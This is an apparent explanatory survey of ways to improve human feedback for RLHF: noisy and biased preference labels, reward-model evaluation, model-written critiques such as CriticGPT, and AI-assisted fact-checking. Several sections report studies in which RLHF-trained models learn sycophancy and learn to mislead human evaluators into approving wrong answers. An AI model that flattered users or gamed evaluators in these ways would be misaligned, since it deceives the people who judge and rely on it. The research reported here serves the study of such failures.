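# Improving human feedback for AI alignment with AI assistance, fine-grained annotation and demonstrations

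## How human judgements train a reward model, and where quality is lost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their outputs. A developer asks people, called annotators or raters, which of two answers is better. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and trains the first model, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the method's flaws, RLHF was already the main way of fine-tuning leading language models before release.

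Training a reward model on human judgements is useful because most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, even though nobody has a formula for helpfulness. But the reward model learns the annotators' mistakes along with their good sense, and the policy is then trained against both.

Researchers have mainly tried to improve the judgements by giving annotators AI help or having AI models do part of the labelling, by asking for more detail than "A is better than B", and by collecting examples of good answers. Each method can improve the labels, but whether the reward model and then the policy also improve depends on what kind of error the method removes.

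### From a verdict to a training target

Before collecting human judgements, the developer usually puts the model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers word by word. Once the model can respond in the form of an answer, the developer samples two responses to a prompt such as "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" Answer A is "Probably not. The wall is very long, but it is only a few metres wide, which should be far too narrow to make out at that distance." Answer B is "Yes. The Great Wall is the only human structure visible from the Moon." An annotator picks A. The record of the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice is called a preference label.

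To turn labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every answer a reward r and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. It converts a difference between two rewards into a probability: 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the difference, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

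p can be read as the share of a population that would prefer A, with each label a random draw from that population, as in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). On this reading, a p of 0.88 allows for honest disagreement, since 12 people in 100 would choose B without making a mistake.

Training the reward model means adjusting it until its predicted probabilities fit the labels. For each pair the loss is

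−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and the training procedure lowers the sum over all pairs. Suppose the reward model already puts A ahead of B by 2. A label in favour of A costs 0.13, while a label in favour of B costs 2.13. The force with which a label moves the scores is one minus the probability that the model gave to that label, so the label for A pulls with a force of 0.12 and the label for B with 0.88. A single mistaken label therefore pulls about seven times as hard as a single correct one. The scores settle where the pulls balance, which is where the predicted probability equals the frequency with which annotators actually chose A.

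The developer then trains the policy, usually to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is (1/β) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, so a larger β weakens the penalty and training pushes harder towards high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the known solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model wrote only A and B, equally often, the trained policy would write A with probability σ(β × difference), where the difference is A's reward minus B's. A difference of 2 gives 88% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 3. Developers approximate this solution with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most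 often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model but leaves the policy unchanged, which saves the compute needed to train it. The developer samples n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. Like β, n controls how strongly the answers are optimised for reward.

### Random error costs labels

Suppose annotators are tired or badly paid and record the wrong choice at a rate e, whatever the content of the answers. Write q for the probability that the recorded label favours A. Either the annotator meant A and recorded it, or meant B and slipped:

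q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Liu and colleagues describe the same thing differently. In their model, an annotator treats some share of the items carelessly and labels those at random. Half of these random labels are right by chance, so a share of 40% careless items is equivalent to a flip rate of e = 0.2. This rate is plausible, since they cite several datasets in which researchers found more than 20% noise.

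For the Great Wall pair, the true reward difference is 2, so p is 0.88. At e = 0.2, the recorded frequency falls to q = 0.73. The labels don't show which choices were slips, so the reward model fits the difference that would produce 0.73, which is about 0.99. This is about half the true difference, but A still has the higher reward. A keeps the higher reward for any e below one half, because q exceeds 0.5 exactly when p does.

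Shrinking the gap between scores does limited damage if their order stays right. Best-of-n loses nothing, because it depends only on the order. A policy trained with β = 2 against a difference of 0.99 ends up about where it would have been with β = 1 against the true difference. But larger differences shrink proportionally more, so a disastrously worse answer ends up scored as only somewhat worse. A true difference of 4 shrinks to 1.32, and at e = 0.2 no difference on a single pair can exceed 1.39, because at least a fifth of the labels will always go the other way.

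The main cost is in the number of labels. The margin by which A wins is

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

and the sampling error in an observed share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels n. For two answers of similar quality, the labels needed to establish the order at a given level of confidence therefore grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². Say 60% of people truly prefer A, and the developer wants the observed margin to be twice its standard error. With perfect recording that takes about 100 labels. At e = 0.2 it takes about 278, and at e = 0.3 about 625.

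Cutting the error rate from 0.3 to 0.2 is as useful as collecting 2.25 times as many labels, so a checking tool that achieves this saves money even if it doubles the price of a label. Cutting the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 is equivalent to 1.78 times as many labels, and cutting it from 0.1 to zero is equivalent to 1.56 times as many. Roughly the same factors apply when a reward model pools many different pairs, provided the two answers in each pair are closely matched and the errors don't depend on what the answers contain.

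### Shared bias does not average out

That last condition can easily fail. Suppose annotators who judge quickly give a bonus of 2.5 to whichever answer sounds more confident. Answer A is better by 2, but B gets the bonus, so the labels reflect a difference of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and only 38% of them favour A. The developer can estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points with 100 labels, and to within half a point with 10,000. Paying for more labels therefore makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

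Stronger optimisation corrects compressed rewards, but it makes this fault worse. In the two-answer example, the trained policy writes A 38% of the time at β = 1 and 12% of the time at β = 4. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens one time in sixteen.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for any trait an answer may have, and apply it to sycophancy (endorsing a user's false belief). Training makes a trait more frequent exactly when the trait correlates positively with exp(β × reward) among the starting model's answers. For a trait that is either present or absent, the size of the shift also depends on how mixed those answers are. If the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, there is little for the reward model to amplify. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and behaviour drifted in every configuration.

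Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They class careless mistakes as tractable within RLHF, but they count it as a fundamental limitation that people can be misled, which allows models to game human evaluations.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found evidence that annotators have such a bias. The study first had crowdworkers rate 900 outputs. One group gave an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusals had the most weight, and factual errors and misreadings of the request had much less.

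They then generated 1,500 further outputs with a hidden instruction that made the model sound assertive or hesitant, simple or complex. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error:

| Style of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
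|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every row. Their counts also fell as the researchers' counts rose, so they reported the fewest errors in the answers that had the most, as in the toy example. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality score.

These findings call for some caution because the reference labels came from the researchers, who knew their own hypothesis and do not claim to be unbiased. Hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, and the correlation with quality does not show which causes which. Hosking and colleagues also saw signs that RLHF had raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but they compared models with different training histories and call the result preliminary.

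Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after a policy has trained against such judgements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. For the reading task, they trained against two reward models in turn, one fitted to human verdicts on arguments of this kind and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest unit tests, which stood in for the simple tests that human checkers write.

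Then 35 evaluators with reading experience and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per reading question and ten per program. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the Chatbot Arena reward model and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. On items the model got wrong both before and after training, false approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, from 46.7% to 70.2%, and from 29.6% to 47.9%, respectively. Evaluators still made an effort, using the full three minutes on reading questions and slightly more time than before on programs. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less.

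These numbers are widely cited as evidence that RLHF teaches models to deceive their judges, but they now need a caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training script had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. For 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but no passage. In programming, the cut removed part of the problem in roughly a third of cases.

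Chandna and colleagues reran one setting, giving both models the full passages and using a newer policy model that could process them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which suggests the original result was fragile. They did not repeat the human study, or rerun training with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. The original paper's first author told them that leaving out the passage was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

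Both sides' findings are compatible because the reward model did not have the passage, so it could not score correctness and could reward only plausibility. The experiment is therefore an extreme case of a biased signal with almost no true signal beside it. The human measurements still show that a policy trained this way can fool people who have the passage in front of them, but not how often ordinary training produces such a policy. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real but think the published effects are much inflated.

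Later work found that some bias enters after the answers have been labelled. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of reward models with those of people for five traits of an answer: length, structured formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The tests of the first three used 100 queries from Chatbot Arena. The mismatch with human judgement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for structured formatting, and the reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as much as people did. Language models asked to act as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Even perfect labels would not remove all of this bias, because a reward model can fit correct labels by relying on the wrong feature.

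Better recruitment may not fix the part that does come from people either. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website that collects votes on chatbot answers, argues that people's preference for length, formatting and agreement often reflects ordinary human judgement rather than labelling mistakes, which makes it hard to remove when votes are collected. Some of the site's users may also vote without reading both answers, which adds ordinary noise.

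### What counts as evidence of a better signal

A method for improving feedback can show its worth at four levels, each harder to reach than the one before:

1. The labels are more accurate against reference labels (carefully checked labels that count as correct), or annotators agree more with one another.
2. The reward model trained on them ranks held-out comparisons more accurately.
3. The policy trained against that reward model gives better answers.
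4. The policy is still better under strong optimisation, with a large β, a long training run or a large n.

Many studies measure only the first level, and often only its weaker half, agreement. Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no reference labels, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known RLHF projects, including agreement both among annotators and between annotators and researchers. A rate of 68%, for example, could come from errors or from differences in taste. If every pair has one right answer and each annotator errs independently 20% of the time, two annotators agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If nobody errs but people's tastes split 80 to 20, the result is also 0.68. A better tool could raise agreement to 100% in the first case, but in the second there are no errors to fix, and pressing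 annotators to agree would destroy information about their preferences.

Annotators can also agree because they all make the same mistake. If five annotators vote on each pair and each errs independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 6% of pairs. On pairs where a confident tone misleads 60% of annotators, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, so the vote is less accurate than a single annotator. A majority label also hides how the votes were split. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, covered in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, concluded that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten.

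At the second level, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of answer pairs from public benchmarks that the reward model puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these pairs come from a fixed collection, whereas during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. As the policy changes, its answers may become less like those in the benchmark. Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences in score, although the formula for the trained policy depends on them exponentially. A reward model can rank 95% of pairs correctly and still give one absurd answer a huge score, which will lead the policy to produce that answer.

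*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar results on three benchmarks by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same way. Reward climbed steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests while the other collapsed. Neither the earlier benchmark scores nor the reward curve during training predicted the collapse.

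Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which presents reward models trained on a mixture of human-checked and model-made labels. As scores on RewardBench, the first standard benchmark, rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes did not change. Sixteen of the top twenty models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so part of the apparent progress may have come from familiarity with one kind of test.

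*RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark's successor, reports that high accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but does not guarantee it, and that the scores predict results better for best-of-n than for PPO training. This is probably because best-of-n chooses among answers from an unchanged model, which stay closer to the kind the reward model was tested on. For PPO, the paper recommends following a top-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one within one's own set-up, since the finished model may not transfer.

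Measuring the policy directly may not show whether it has improved, because people usually do the measuring, and they are often similar to the annotators and under the same time pressure. Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and evaluation will then occur together. If a confident tone misled the annotators, it will also mislead the evaluators, and they will prefer the new policy. A trustworthy evaluation needs a standard that the annotators did not supply, such as an answer key, a test suite or experts with plenty of time.

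A policy can look sound after weak optimisation but fail after strong optimisation, so the two need separate tests. Whether training increases or reduces a trait depends on the trait's average reward when β is small, but on its highest rewards when β is large, because exp(β × reward) lets a few very high scores outweigh everything else. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which corrective answers score better on average, but rare agreeable answers with extreme scores reverse the effect as β grows. To detect this, an experimenter has to increase β or n step by step and track quality with a measure other than the reward.

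### The remedies and their drawbacks

The three families of remedy all appear in the survey by Casper and colleagues, with reservations that have aged fairly well.

An AI model can write a critique (a list of an answer's faults) for the annotator to check, or it can do the judging itself, which cuts costs. But in the three sets of experiments that the survey cites, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. AI judges can also share failure modes that people lack, such as a weakness to certain adversarial inputs, so their errors may not average out any better than human bias does. Using AI feedback also creates a bootstrapping problem, because somebody has to make sure that the model giving the feedback is itself aligned. Annotators can also rely too much on AI help and do worse with it than without it on items where the AI is wrong.

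The second family is fine-grained feedback, in which annotators mark particular passages of an answer or rate it separately for qualities such as correctness and relevance. Process supervision, which judges each step of a multi-step solution, rests on the same idea, though Casper and colleagues list it separately. The added detail might yield a better reward model, but it makes every label more expensive, and in 2023 they thought the approach had been studied too little to tell whether the benefit was worth the expense. Asking for more specific judgements may not make them reliable, since the crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment were asked specifically about factual errors and the confident tone still misled them.

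With demonstrations, people show what they want instead of judging what a model has produced. A developer can train the policy to imitate the examples, or can use inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the demonstrator was pursuing some reward function and infers it. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, and the system does not have to learn from its own attempts. But they take more effort and skill to produce than judgements, and the demonstrator's ability limits their quality, so Casper and colleagues call for more research on learning from imperfect demonstrations.

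## Showing annotators critiques written by a model

Showing annotators a list of possible faults before they judge an answer can reduce their mistakes. A model reads the question and the answer, quotes the passages that look wrong and explains why. The annotator keeps the correct comments, edits or deletes the others, adds any faults the model missed and then gives a verdict. The developer trains the reward model on these verdicts as usual.

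Showing annotators critiques should help if checking a claimed fault is easier than finding one. A programmer who would need an hour to find a bug may need only a minute to confirm it once a comment points to the right line. Critiques could reduce errors from haste, and perhaps some errors that annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone. But every annotator sees comments from the same model, so they also share any mistakes the critiques introduce, and collecting more labels won't average those out.

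### Finding flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea at OpenAI on summaries that answer a question about one aspect of a text. In one example, the narrator of a story describes the quiet King Steve, who turns out to be the hero of the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

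The researchers collected human-written summaries and critiques and fine-tuned language models to imitate them. They also trained the same models to predict whether an answer had any flaw and whether a given critique was helpful. Then they asked annotators to list every flaw they could find in summaries of fairly long passages. In half of the reviews, annotators also saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. Annotators could copy a critique into their list with one click and then edit it.

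With critiques written by a model, people found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the model comments they used. Unassisted annotators found flaws in 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted annotators found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but people also found a larger number of serious errors and inaccuracies.

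Annotators who saw critiques might have listed more flaws only because they clicked on whatever the model offered. To check this, the researchers had annotators write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Other annotators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of these summaries also judged all the comments and considered 71% valid with assistance and 73% without, so the extra comments were about as sound as the ones people wrote alone. The number of valid comments per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

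The implications for preference labels are less clear. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help annotators compare answers, but found that task harder to work with and switched to flaw-finding. Annotators also agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, but this result doesn't suggest that critiques of summaries are easier to judge than the summaries themselves. The task also gave assistance little chance to help, since people could do it unaided in about ten minutes at most.

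### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A critique conveys only what the model puts into words. To measure how much information is lost, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. First, they chose the answer that the model predicted was less likely to contain a flaw. Second, they had the model criticise both answers, asked a person how valid and severe each criticism was, and chose the answer with the milder one. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

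For summaries, the prediction picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap did not appear to shrink with larger models. The prediction also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries may be harmless if the model recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are often weak, without identifying what is wrong with a particular one. It could also mean that the model detects specific faults but fails to report them, so annotators get no help with those faults. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

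In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) returned to this question with computer code, training classifiers to recognise programs into which people had inserted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, model-written critiques caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model can therefore point out bugs that such a classifier misses, which makes the classifier a doubtful measure of which bugs the model can find.

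### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

The main product of that work was CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. Saunders and colleagues had trained their critic by imitation, while McAleese and colleagues used RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. This raises the original problem again, because an annotator who ranks two critiques may not know which bugs the code contains. Their solution was to put the bugs in themselves:

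1. A contractor takes a Python program written by ChatGPT, adds a subtle bug and describes it as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. Each gets a score from 1 to 7 for whether it mentions the inserted bug, whether it misses anything serious, whether it contains nitpicks or invented bugs, how concise it is and how good it is overall.
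3. The researchers fit a reward model to the overall rankings.
4. They train the critic with PPO to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

An inserted bug gives annotators one known error to check critiques against. Annotators agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests on both inserted and natural errors.

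A drawback of the method is that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, and CriticGPT learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among them.

Annotators have to sort the serious points in a model's critique from the trivial ones. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside the folder /safedir, and the function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. This is a real security hole, since a path into /safedir2 also begins with "/safedir". But CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, and warned vaguely of vulnerabilities. An annotator who accepts the whole critique will mark the program down partly for a fault that hardly matters.

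### Completeness against false alarms

A critique that lists more faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure forces the critic to begin quoting a passage from the answer, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four critiques. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques. Two more rounds of eight bring the total to 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28.

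From these 28, the procedure selects the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ sets how much an additional comment is worth. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. At λ = 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. At λ = 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers tried four settings, which gave an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used four as the default. A developer can change λ without retraining the critic.

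McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best policy. A simplified case shows why the answer depends on the annotators. Take two programs, one with a bug and one without, and an annotator who believes every comment. The annotator picks the program that has no comments, or guesses if both or neither have any. If the critic flags the real bug with probability c and, independently, raises a false alarm about the sound program with probability f, the annotator picks the sound program with probability

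½(1 + c − f)

A thorough critic with c = 0.8 and f = 0.4 leads to 70% correct labels, and a cautious one with c = 0.6 and f = 0.1 leads to 75%. But if annotators reject three-quarters of the false alarms and none of the real bugs, the thorough critic leads to 85% and the cautious one to 79%. The thorough critic may therefore suit experienced programmers but not hurried crowdworkers.

Other systems strike different balances. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) marks likely errors in a translation before a person scores it. The system that marks them is tuned to miss few errors, because raters spend much of their effort searching for them.

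OpenAI's automatic code reviewer for developers errs in the other direction. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accept that it misses some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

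Suppose a serious bug wastes 60 minutes if nobody catches it, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a minor bug that wastes 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%. Trębacz and colleagues add that more false alarms are acceptable in automated checks used in training than in a reviewer whose comments people read. Critiques for annotators fall between these cases, because a person reads them but the verdict is used in training.

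### What the critiques did for contractors

McAleese and colleagues evaluated CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on naturally occurring errors. The natural errors came from programs that an earlier annotator had rated poorly for a clear reason. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time on natural errors, and preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs.

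The contractors who wrote the human critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code. The researchers attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. OpenAI drew the contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data, so the comparison is fair for the RLHF of the time, though better reviewers could probably have beaten the model.

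To test CriticGPT as an assistant, the researchers filled in the review form with its comments and let contractors edit them. The contractors often kept or deleted comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. On natural errors, the resulting critiques were much more complete than those written by unassisted people, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted people. Contractors preferred these joint critiques to unassisted ones 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted ones.

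So contractors did filter out false claims made by the model, but they missed some and ended up with more false claims than they would have produced alone. Whether their verdicts improved depends on how much weight they gave those claims, which an evaluation of written critiques doesn't measure.

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe another experiment that comes much closer to preference labelling. For hard programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the test suite with one that failed. Contractors had up to 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had needed many samples to find a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt at each program. They had also not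 yet added the search procedure. Still, the result matters because this was their direct test of whether critiques make people's choices between two answers more accurate, and it used the test suite rather than annotators to determine which answer was correct.

### Problems in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, another annotator reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the annotator substantially lowered the rating because of a problem described in the critique. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

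The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the increase from 6% may overstate how much the critiques helped annotators find errors. Suppose a second annotator working alone would downgrade 60 of 1,000 answers, and the critic flags 250 answers that include all 60. That annotator would downgrade 24% of the flagged answers even without seeing the critiques, so showing them would have had no effect. If the critic had instead flagged answers at random, the whole increase would come from showing annotators the critiques. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these extremes.

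To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to give the same flagged answers to two groups of annotators and show the critiques to only one group. They would also need to know which answers were faulty, because a persuasive but mistaken critique lowers ratings too.

Selection alone would still be useful. In the imaginary case, the developer could find the same 60 bad answers by paying for 250 second reviews instead of 1,000. McAleese and colleagues found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they started with answers whose critiques had high reward scores.

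### How people do with newer critics

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. In one condition, participants saw two answers from a model and had to settle on the right option. In another, they also saw two critiques by the same model. These are the shares of questions that people got right:

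| Questions and model | Answers only | Answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Maths, 72B | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, 7B | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, 72B | 67.2% | 64.1% |

The percentages fit 64 judgements per condition, so the changes amount to gains of two, one and five correct answers and a loss of two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Wen, Lou and colleagues are more hopeful because they compare people's accuracy with the model's own at the previous stage, which people usually exceeded. This shows that people can improve on what a model gives them, but not that the critiques caused the improvement.

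OpenAI's code reviewer has had far more use than CriticGPT, which Trębacz and colleagues consider unsuitable for practical deployment. The reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs, while CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. On changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46%.

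These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether developers acted on a comment, but developers might also act on a comment that is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but they give no controlled comparison with developers who worked without the reviewer. They also warn of over-reliance, where teams treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe.

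Other researchers train critics without asking whether the critiques help people. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic when its critique leads to a revision that the method rates above other answers. This needs less human annotation than CriticGPT did, but it rewards the critic for helping another model revise. Such a critique might be too long or too technical for an annotator to check.

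### The missing experiment

The obvious way to test whether critiques improve RLHF is to have one group of annotators label answers with critiques and a comparable group label them without. Researchers would then fit a reward model to each set of labels, train two copies of the same policy, one against each reward model, and compare the results using a measure that comes from neither group. McAleese and colleagues describe essentially this comparison as the ideal evaluation, but they considered it too expensive and instead assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. No published study making this comparison had been found as of October 2026.

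They also give a reason to doubt the assumption. Critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. There is some evidence for this from related tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

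*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a conference paper based on a single AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish that annotators anchor on a shared critique, but if they do, their agreement will rise whether or not the critique is right.

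Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, ran the nearest test of how critiques affect the reward model. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of answer pairs with different amounts of help, then used each set to improve a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels made without help raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators saw AI-written notes on the type of task and the qualities a good answer should have, and 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure.

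Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the notes alone is close to the noise. The 3.2-point gain is well above that, and it shows that better-equipped annotators can produce a better reward model. But the annotators received several kinds of help together, and critiques of the answers were not a separate part of that help.

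Some recent work does measure the effect on the policy, but it studies a different intervention. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate mainly to produce training rewards, and helping people is secondary. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human-written critiques to train a reward model that writes its own. It kept the same 60,000 preference labels throughout, and the reward model improved as it added human critiques for up to 12,000 of the pairs.

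They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against this reward model. On Arena-Hard v2, which tests answers to difficult user requests, the policy scored 21.4, compared with 19.2 for a policy trained against a reward model that learned only from preference outcomes. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the scores were 87.1 and 83.7. Because the labels never changed, the gain came from training the reward model on the reasons one answer was better. This result doesn't show whether annotators would choose more accurately after reading a model's critique, or whether a policy would benefit if they did.

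## Which kinds of AI help make annotators more accurate

A critique tells the annotator that something is wrong with an answer. A developer can instead show only the evidence, such as search results or a quotation from a web page, without a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared these kinds of help. The researchers chose fact-checking because chatbots often produce false or misleading statements and human raters already find the task hard.

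### Sending people the doubtful cases

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Bard chatbot (now Gemini) gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating was the reference label.

Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts by imitating human-written examples. The AI checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, copies out the most relevant quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. It runs this process 50 times per sentence. The researchers dropped the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average, and took the majority verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs give the verdict "accurate", the final verdict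 is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

The checker matched the reference label on 87.7% of the sentences. Annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, could search the web themselves but had no particular skill in fact-checking. Individually they scored 75.1%. A majority vote of five or six annotators per sentence scored 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for this vote, which is still below the checker.)

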